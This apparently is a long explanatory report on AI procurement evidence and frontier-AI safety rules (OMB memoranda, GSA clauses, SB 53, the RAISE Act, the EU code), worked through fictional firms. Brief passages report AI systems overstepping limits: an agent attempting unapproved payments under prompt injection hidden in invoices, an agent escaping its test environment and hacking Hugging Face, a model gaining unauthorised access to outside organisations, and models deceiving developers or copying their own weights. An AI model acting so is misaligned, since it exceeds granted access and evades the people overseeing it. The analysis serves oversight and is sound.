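A buyer can set a safety baseline without a law like the EU AI Act by refusing to sign a contract until the seller supplies certain documents. Most buyers keep their terms private, but the US government publishes its terms, mainly in memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending. Two of these memoranda are by OMB's director, Russell Vought. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) sets out what agencies must do before they use AI for important decisions. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025) lists the documents agencies must request from vendors of language models.

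### Minimum practices for high-impact AI

M-25-21 defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, health or critical infrastructure. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including patient diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and deciding claims for federal benefits. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does not fit the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

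There are seven practices. They bind the agency, but it needs a vendor's help with most of them.

| Practice | What the agency must do | What a vendor could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for expected real-world results and plan how to reduce risks | Test access, or results on the agency's data |
| Impact assessment | Record purpose, data, effects on the public, costs, an independent review and a signed acceptance of the risk | Summary of training data and known limits |
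| Monitoring | Look for harmful effects and for changes to the system or its use | Logs and notices of changes |
| Training | Teach staff to interpret the output and act on it | Guides and courses |
| Human oversight | Assign accountability and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe | Controls to pause or override the system |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review where appropriate | Records of how the system reached a result |
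| Feedback | Let users and the public comment where appropriate | A channel for complaints |

None of the practices has a numerical threshold, so each agency decides what error rate it can tolerate. The independent reviewer must not have helped develop the system but works for the same agency, so the review is a first-party assessment.

Agencies often cannot inspect a vendor's model. In that case, M-25-21 tells them to query the service and observe its answers, or to send the vendor test data and obtain the results. Sending the data is cheaper, but the vendor then tests its own product and could train on the test items. Elsewhere, the memorandum encourages agencies to check for such training.

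An agency can skip the practices during a pilot of limited scale and duration if its chief AI officer certifies the pilot. The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific system after a written risk assessment shows that following the practice would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

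### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices, and had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review breast exams, and had withdrawn or retired four others. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the monitoring protocols and independent review were incomplete. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor published an updated inventory.

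Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying uses. The Department of Energy moved two Microsoft Copilot tools out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may well be correct, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the agency that would have to do the extra work also decides whether it is necessary. The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses, and in September its inspector general called for better classifications, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

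In hiring, whether an AI tool counts as high-impact can depend on the words "principal basis". M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the presumed high-impact uses. But according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the government's personnel office advised in August that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. The two positions are compatible if a human evaluator actually makes the decision, so that the AI's output is not its principal basis. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a tool that ranks applicants is high-risk even when a recruiter makes the final decision.

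Waivers have been rare. FedScoop describes one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool did not need a waiver because the Department of Energy had classified it as not high-impact. Agencies have little reason to request a waiver when they can reclassify the use instead.

In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency had not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. A federal agency's use of a tool is therefore not enough for a private buyer to assume that the tool has passed the seven practices.

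### What language-model vendors must hand over

M-26-04, dated 11 December 2025, implements an executive order that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its purpose is narrower than safety, but the documents are ones that a safety reviewer would also want. In every new solicitation for a language model, an agency must request at least:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses;
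- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, risks and test scores;
- resources that help users operate the product properly, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles.

An agency that needs more can ask about the model's standing instructions, content filters, attack tests and bias evaluations. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency can also ask what the vendor has added to it. OMB advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026, and the memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

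Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only "to the extent practicable". The memorandum also sets no pass mark, so a card with mediocre scores satisfies the request if the agency concludes that the model complies with the principles. Large developers already publish most of these documents, so meeting the minimum takes them little extra work and gives buyers little new information.

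The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, has added stronger terms on changes and incidents in a clause on language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a contractor has seven calendar days to notify the government of a change that materially weakens safeguards, increases bias or degrades performance. The government may run its own automated tests for safety and other factors, and may suspend use at any time. The contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

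These terms let the buyer test the product and stop using it, rather than rely only on a document. But some of the criteria are too vague for a vendor to know what evidence to prepare. GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" after complaints, but kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what this phrase meant.

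GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* warned that, under an earlier draft of the clause, small businesses built on a frequently updated commercial platform might struggle to keep up with change notices. The final clause still requires such notices.

### What private buyers use

A private buyer usually starts with a security questionnaire, a spreadsheet of perhaps a few hundred questions. Recent versions cover which model a product uses, whether the supplier trains on customer data, how it tests for prompt injection and how much notice it gives before changing the model. This is a second-party assessment because the buyer carries it out, but the supplier provides the answers. A "yes" to "Do you test for prompt injection?" could mean 1,000 attempts last week or three attempts last year, so a good questionnaire includes a request for the latest test report.

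Suppliers increasingly use language models to draft their answers, which saves time but makes a coherent answer weaker evidence that the supplier understands its system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that AI-generated safety documents can appear coherent even if nobody at the firm understands the system. A buyer can check for that understanding quickly by asking the engineer responsible to explain two or three answers in a call.

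The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry group, offers a common set of questions. Its AI Controls Matrix, published in July 2025, contains 243 control objectives in 18 domains and separates the responsibilities of the model provider, the firm that builds an application and the customer. Under the group's STAR for AI programme, a supplier at level 1 posts its own answers to the matrix's questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, in a public registry. Level 2 builds on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Posting the answers saves the supplier from repeating them for every customer and makes false ones easier to discover, but outsiders may not have checked them.

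For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service provider's security controls and, if the provider chooses, its controls for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often 6 to 12 months, and lists the accountant's tests and any failures.

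Two parts of a SOC 2 report deserve more attention than they usually get. One lists controls that the customer must operate, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave. The other lists outside suppliers whose controls the accountant did not examine. If the developer of the underlying model is on that second list, the report contains no test of the developer's controls. A SOC 2 report also doesn't normally measure how often a model makes mistakes, unless the provider has made accuracy part of its commitments.

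Many suppliers put these documents on a trust portal, a website where anyone can read certificates and policies but visitors must sign a confidentiality agreement to read reports. A careful buyer also asks for a contract that guarantees notice of incidents within a fixed number of hours, advance notice of model changes, a period to test the new version, and the right to cancel if the tests go badly.

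### A 60-person firm and its evidence file

Caldmere, a fictional firm with 60 employees, sells insurers an AI agent that reads home damage claims, asks claimants for missing documents and drafts payments. The agent runs on a language model that Caldmere rents from a large developer. Caldmere keeps the following file for version 4.1 of the agent.

| Item | Contents | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
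| Use statement | Types of claim covered, forbidden uses | Public |
| AI-CAIQ answers | Caldmere's self-assessment | Public |
| System description | Components, versions, permissions and data flows | Customers |
| Control map | Each requirement with its control, test and owner | Customers |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Accountant's tests of Caldmere's own controls | Customers |
| Test reports | Version, method, results and failures | Customers get a summary, the auditor everything |
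| Exceptions and risk acceptances | Departures from a requirement, with reasons, limits and signatures | The customer concerned and the auditor |
| Logs | Actions by the agent and by staff | Each customer sees its own, the auditor takes samples |
| Incident register | Failures, causes and repairs | Affected customers get a report, the auditor everything |
| Change register | Every release, with tests and approval | Auditor |
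| Risk register | Known risks, owners and planned measures | Auditor |
| Supplier file | The model's system card, contract terms, the developer's SOC 2 report and change notices | The card is public; the developer's terms govern the rest |

The same file could serve a federal agency that pays disaster claims. That use would probably be high-impact, so the agency would need the test reports and logs for its own assessment. The developer would supply most of the documents that M-26-04 lists, and none of them would cover payments.

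### One requirement, from control to residual risk

Every insurer that buys the agent asks that it not approve payments alone. Caldmere first has to make this precise, because a claims handler could approve €1,840 for a roofer and the agent could then change the bank account. A human would have approved a payment, but not the one that was sent. Caldmere therefore claims that no payment leaves the system unless one of the insurer's handlers has approved that payee, bank account and amount.

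The control is a payment service that runs outside the model. The agent's login lets it draft payments but not approve them. A handler approves a draft with a separate login and a code from a phone. The approval is valid for one payment within 30 minutes, and any change to the payee, account or amount cancels it.

Caldmere tests the payment service directly by sending it 50 requests of each of 12 forbidden kinds. In the first round, the service rejected 11 kinds but accepted all 50 requests of the twelfth, which reused an old approval to pay the same bill twice. Caldmere fixed the fault, and the service rejected all 600 requests in the second round. The test report includes both rounds because the first shows that the tests can find a fault.

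The rule of three would be misleading here, because 50 nearly identical requests to ordinary software reveal little more than one would. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the 12 kinds cover all the ways around the control, and an experienced reviewer's judgement is a better guide to that than a formula.

Caldmere also attacks the whole agent. Testers make 900 attempts to trick it into paying, for instance by hiding instructions in a repair invoice. In 41 of them, the agent sends the payment service a request to release money without approval, and the service rejects all 41. The other 859 attacks never reach the payment service, so they are evidence only about the model. A sales brochure could truthfully advertise 900 attacks without an unauthorised payment, but that would overstate the evidence for the control.

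The log for one claim looks like this:

| Time | Actor | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Agent 4.1 | Drafts payment of €1,840 to a roofer | Draft saved |
| 09:14:05 | Agent 4.1 | Requests release | Refused, no approval |
| 09:31:40 | Handler 117 | Approves the draft | Approval valid until 10:01:40 |
| 09:32:11 | Agent 4.1 | Changes the roofer's bank account | Approval cancelled |
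| 09:32:19 | Handler 117 | Approves the changed draft | Approval valid until 10:02:19 |
| 09:32:20 | Payment service | Releases €1,840 | Paid |

The agent changed the account after the first approval, perhaps because of a forged e-mail, and the handler approved the new account eight seconds later. The control worked as designed, but the payment may still have gone to a thief. An auditor should ask what the handler looked at before approving the new account.

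To check the whole claim, an auditor should pick 60 payments from the insurer's bank statement and look for the approval behind each one. The auditor should not pick them from Caldmere's log, because a payment that bypassed the system would not appear there.

One insurer wants the agent to pay for a first hotel night after a flood without waiting for a handler. Caldmere allows this as an exception, up to €200 per claim and €10,000 per day, and the payment service enforces both limits. The insurer's head of claims has signed the exception, which expires on 31 March 2027. The file records that these payments do not meet the requirement, rather than treating the limits as a form of approval.

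The largest residual risk is the handler who approves without reading. With the insurer's consent, Caldmere slipped 200 false drafts into the handlers' queue. The handlers caught 164 and approved 36, so they missed 18 percent. In a separate check of past claims, the agent drafted a wrong payment in 1 claim out of 500, with an average overpayment of €900. The expected loss per claim, with the formula from the telephone company's example, is

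0.002 × 0.18 × €900 ≈ €0.32

or about €16,200 a year for an insurer with 50,000 claims. With only 200 false drafts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 23 percent, which gives a loss between about €11,000 and €21,000 even if the other two numbers are exact. The estimate leaves out the flood payments and any fraudster who discovers how quickly the handlers click.

The insurer's head of claims has to accept this risk or pay for a better check, such as a phone call whenever a bank account changes. Barrett and colleagues propose that someone making this decision also write down what they do not understand and whether it matters. The head of claims might write, "I do not know why the agent sometimes requests release without approval, and I accept this because the payment service blocks those requests."

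### Who sees which evidence

Caldmere releases the evidence about payments in three access tiers because the file's attack prompts would help thieves and its logs contain claimants' addresses.

| Audience | Evidence about the payment requirement |
|---|---|
| Public | A statement that a person approves every payment except small emergency payments that an insurer has authorised |
| Customer, under confidentiality | The exact claim, the 12 kinds of request, both rounds of results, the 41 release requests, its own logs and its own exceptions |
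| Auditor only | Attack prompts, source code, logs from all customers, every customer's exceptions |

The public statement has to mention the exception, because "a person approves every payment" would be false. Customers need to know about the 41 release requests. Otherwise, an insurer could connect the agent to a payment system that lacks the same control without knowing that the agent tries to pay on its own.

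The drawback of the auditor's tier is that a customer, without the prompts, cannot repeat the attack tests and has to trust the auditor's account of them. The customer can rely less on the auditor by writing 50 attacks of its own and running them before it signs. The results would also show whether Caldmere's tests missed an obvious approach.

### What only the model's developer can show

An insurer's questionnaire will contain questions that Caldmere cannot answer from its own records. Caldmere doesn't know what data the developer trained the model on, what the developer's unpublished tests found, which of the developer's employees can read customers' prompts, or how often other customers have reported the same fault. It can pass on the system card and the developer's contractual promises. A benchmark grade for the model would not cover Caldmere's tools and instructions. To answer several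 of the questions honestly, Caldmere has to say that it does not know, then explain what it has done to depend less on the answer.

OMB acknowledges in M-26-04 that the information available through an intermediary depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. The GSA clause puts more pressure on the intermediary, which, according to Wiley, must use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors and demonstrate compliance through their attestations. A firm with 60 employees has little power to get an attestation from a developer thousands of times its size. The government has more power as a customer, but it often buys through intermediaries like Caldmere.

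The missing evidence matters little for payments, because the payment service would stop an unauthorised release from almost any model. It matters a great deal for the requirement that the agent not undervalue claims from people who write poor English. No server can block that error, and Caldmere can only look for it in the outputs, without knowing how the model acquired the tendency or whether the developer has already measured it.

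Barrett and colleagues conclude that firms in Caldmere's position would benefit from component safety cases, and that frontier developers do not currently supply them. The developer would write such a case about the model alone, and the customer could include that case in the safety case for its whole system. Car manufacturers already work in a similar way. The supplier of a braking chip doesn't know which car will contain the chip, so it states its assumptions about the car, and the manufacturer checks that they hold.

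In Caldmere's case, the developer might claim that a particular model version obeys instructions hidden in documents in fewer than 5 percent of attempts of the kinds listed, provided the application marks which text comes from outsiders. Caldmere would then have to show that its agent marks claimants' documents as outside text. A system card may report a similar failure rate, but it rarely states the conditions under which a customer may rely on that rate.

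Barrett and colleagues reached this conclusion while working through the example of an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its machines. They were able to use a published safety case from Google DeepMind as a possible component. The exercise shows how component cases could fit together, but no real customer took part. Developers also have reasons to hesitate to provide a component case, since it could expose them to liability for uses they never saw. A cautious legal department could attach so many conditions that no customer would meet them all. The case would also need revision with every new model.

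### What a model update does to old evidence

M-25-21's definition of a significant modification includes any update that changes an AI application's impact enough to make earlier evaluations or documentation misleading. Agencies must plan to reassess a high-impact system after such a change. If Caldmere's developer retires the old model and Caldmere moves to its successor, only part of its evidence file will still apply.

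| Evidence | After the update |
|---|---|
| Direct tests of the payment service | Still valid if Caldmere has not changed the service |
| 41 release requests in 900 attacks | Out of date, repeat the attacks |
| 1 wrong draft in 500 claims | Out of date, repeat the check |
| Handlers' miss rate of 18 percent | Doubtful, because the new model may make different mistakes |
| Logs | Valid as a history of the old version |
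| SOC 2 report | Valid for its period, but no evidence about the new model |
| Developer's system card | Replace with the new model's card |

This is a good reason to put controls outside the model where possible, since evidence for them lasts longer, and to record the model version in every test report. Developers often let customers keep using a dated version for a while, which gives a firm time to repeat its tests before switching. If the developer changes the filters around the model without changing the version name, the firm may not notice that its evidence has expired.

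The handlers' miss rate is easy to overlook, because Caldmere has changed neither the handlers nor their screens. Suppose the new model makes half as many mistakes, 1 in 1,000 claims, but explains its wrong drafts so convincingly that handlers now miss 40 percent of them. With the same average overpayment, the expected loss becomes

0.001 × 0.40 × €900 × 50,000 = €18,000 a year

which is more than the €16,200 before the update. If Caldmere repeated only the tests of the model, it would record an improvement and have no reason to warn its customers.

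## Published safety frameworks: the EU code, California and New York

The developer of Caldmere's language model could answer many of the questions that Caldmere had to leave open for its customers. Legislators have begun to require some of these answers from the largest developers, though mainly about catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. In the EU, a code of practice explains how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Under all three, the developer writes its own safety framework, chooses most of the limits in it, follows it and reports on each major model.

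### Which developers the rules cover

Legislators use the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training as a rough measure of its capability. SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A firm that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. If the firm and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

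The AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and applies regardless of revenue. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, says that every firm that deploys a model above this threshold in the EU has to meet the Act's safety requirements unless the Commission's AI Office grants a waiver.

A common estimate of the operations in a training run is

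6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 3 × 10^25 operations. It would fall under the EU rules but not under California's.

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 firms would have to follow it. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold. The number of models that pass California's threshold could also grow, though more slowly, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year from January 2027.

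New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth their original size. The amended law, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, nearly copies SB 53 but has a few stricter duties.

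### What counts as a catastrophe

Both state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
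- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, and a fall in share prices does not count as property damage. It also excludes many serious harms. If a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides in 200 separate incidents, none would reach the threshold. If a criminal gang directed a model through each step of an attack on a hospital network, the attack would probably fall outside the second category because humans supervised it.

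The EU code covers that attack and sets no minimum number of victims. Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society.

### What California and New York require

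A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website. SB 53 lists ten topics. The framework has to describe how the developer:

1. incorporates national and international standards and good industry practice;
2. sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
3. applies safeguards when an assessment calls for them;
4. reviews assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
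5. uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updates the framework;
7. protects unreleased model weights against theft and tampering;
8. identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. makes sure that its staff carry all this out;
10. manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models.

None of the ten topics has a minimum. A developer that wrote "we use outside parties where we consider it useful" would arguably have described its approach to the fifth topic. New York requires a description "in detail", so its regulator has better grounds to reject such a sentence.

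The framework becomes binding once the developer publishes it, since both states can fine a large developer for not following its own framework. The developer can still change the framework, and neither law requires approval for a change that weakens a safeguard. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report includes the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in its system card instead of a separate report.

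Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries matter because a developer may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, and the public gets no transparency report during that time.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer follows its framework, so SB 53 relies partly on employees to report problems. It protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and normally inform directors about reports every quarter.

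### Incidents and penalties

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer establishes, or reasonably believes, that it happened | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
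| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005 percent of sales. The EU maximum for the same revenue in euros is €600 million. Both state laws apply these penalties only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents.

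The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the state laws involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

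In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's definition would cover a break-in like this that hurt nobody only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in that way. The EU code, by contrast, lists cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that a signatory must report within five days.

### The EU code, from framework to Model Report

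The EU code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models, and Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must still meet their duties under the AI Act, and those that sign can show compliance by following the code.

Like California, the EU code requires developers to start with a framework, but it prescribes more of the contents. The developer must justify its criteria for acceptable risk, describe the safeguards it would need at each level of danger, and estimate when its models will reach the next level. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting the framework. At least once a year, it must check whether the framework is still adequate and record any cases where it did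 not follow the framework.

Before a release, the developer identifies the risks and writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm. It tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether each risk is acceptable. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

To make that decision, the developer defines risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must describe abilities the current model lacks, so that the developer decides in advance what would count as a higher risk. The developer also adds a safety margin for errors, such as tests that miss some of the model's abilities. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

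Independent outside evaluators must test the model too. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and calls for access to versions with the fewest safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model can do. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case it must allow for the extra uncertainty but may still release the model, so a shortage of evaluators would weaken this requirement even if every developer complied with the code.

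The security chapter requires developers to plan for at least a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. Developers must also plan for insiders, including a model trying to copy its own weights. The explicit minimum does not include attacks by foreign intelligence services, which have far more money, but developers must consider other attackers they expect.

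The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the day of release. It contains:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
- a description of the safeguards and their limitations;
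- available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers;
- a high-level account of how the developer plans to improve its models over the next six months.

The first item resembles a safety case, and the random samples let an official look for faulty tests. Suppose an evaluation of 200 questions produced a low score because 40 of the model's answers were cut off. The chance that five random samples would include at least one cut-off answer is about 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent. The AI Office can ask for more samples if five are not enough.

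The developer must update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if the report's justification no longer holds. It must keep technical documentation for ten years after release and incident records for at least five years. The public gets much less information than the AI Office, because a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove commercially sensitive information.

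### One risk under both regimes

Brannoch, an invented developer with annual revenue of $2 billion, has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and must find out whether the model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. The state laws and the EU code all name this risk, so Brannoch cannot leave it out, but none of them specifies how much help is too much.

Brannoch will consider the model too dangerous for general release without extra safeguards if it at least doubles a novice's chance of success. It recruits 60 volunteers with no laboratory experience and gives them a harmless planning task of similar difficulty. Of the 30 who use the model, 12 succeed, compared with 7 of the 30 who have only a search engine. The success rate with the model is about 1.7 times as high, which is below Brannoch's limit of 2.

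With groups this small, however, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.8, so the model might not help at all, or it might nearly quadruple a novice's chances.

In California, Brannoch could publish a summary such as:

> We tested whether the model gives novices substantial help with biological weapons. It did not reach our threshold. One outside organisation took part in the tests.

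This covers the assessment, the result and the outside evaluators. SB 53 does not expressly require the number of volunteers or the confidence interval, so a reader might not learn how weak the evidence is. Brannoch may also redact details for public safety, which is sensible for anything that would help an attacker. It must then describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, but the law does not require it to send that version to the state.

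The AI Office would receive the full results, the method and the samples. Because the code requires a safety margin, Brannoch would have to explain why a measured factor of 1.7 is acceptable when the true factor could be 3.8. It might repeat the study with more people, or assume that the model has crossed the limit and release it with filters on questions about dangerous pathogens. If it used filters, it would have to test them against people trying to get around them.

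| Matter | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| The limit of 2 | Brannoch chooses it and publishes its approach | Brannoch chooses it and justifies it to the AI Office |
| The study's results | Public summary | Full results to the AI Office, at most a summary to the public |
| Outside testing | Brannoch states how far outsiders were involved | Required, with exceptions |
| Details that would help an attacker | Brannoch may redact them and keep the original | The AI Office receives them, the public does not |
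| Decision to release | Brannoch | Brannoch, though the Commission can later intervene |

A competitor could choose a laxer limit than Brannoch's and still comply, as with Orvessa's limit for its ranking tool. In the EU, it would have to defend that choice to a regulator that can compare the two limits. Under California's rules, anyone who reads both frameworks would have to make the comparison themselves.

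### Signatures and the first enforcement steps

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. Many signatories are too small for the safety chapter to apply to them, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how many developers follow that chapter.

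A developer that does not sign the code has to demonstrate compliance in another way. Kodama and Chen quote guidelines in which the Commission suggests that such a developer compare its own measures with the code's, and warns of more requests for information and access. Firms with models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

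The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order safeguards and impose fines. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) describes a regulation, in effect since 10 August, that sets out how developers must provide access and how the Commission selects independent experts.

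The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most capable models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

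In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A month later, Euronews reported that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

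Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Signatories to the code also agree to manage risks during development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. If the exclusion applies to agents being tested, the Commission's strongest powers might not cover a dangerous model until its developer releases it.

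*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies in late November. None of these accounts reports a fine or a finding that a developer broke the rules. But the requests show that the AI Office will ask for more than a developer chooses to disclose. California's law gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to do this.

### How much the published documents disclose

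The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores what developers disclose about their main models. The 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator met, on topics such as training data, computing power, risks and use after release. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall does not prove that the same firms disclosed 18 points less.

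Developers score points on the index for disclosing information, even bad news, and most of its indicators have little to do with catastrophic risk. IBM's score is therefore weak evidence of how well the company would handle a dangerous model. The index is more useful for finding subjects that nearly all developers say nothing about. In 2025 these included training data and the effects of models after release, and SB 53 requires little disclosure about either.

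*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best existing practices from all 12 would have scored 52 percent, so developers could improve considerably by adopting one another's practices. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or defined the capabilities at which they would pause development.

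The scores measure written promises, and a firm with a thin framework may take precautions it has not described. The researchers also took their criteria from older industries, where engineers have decades of accident data to support numerical limits. But the scores are a fair guide to what an attorney general could enforce, because a state cannot fine a developer for breaking an unwritten promise. They were produced before SB 53 took effect, so they cannot show whether the law has improved the frameworks.

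### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

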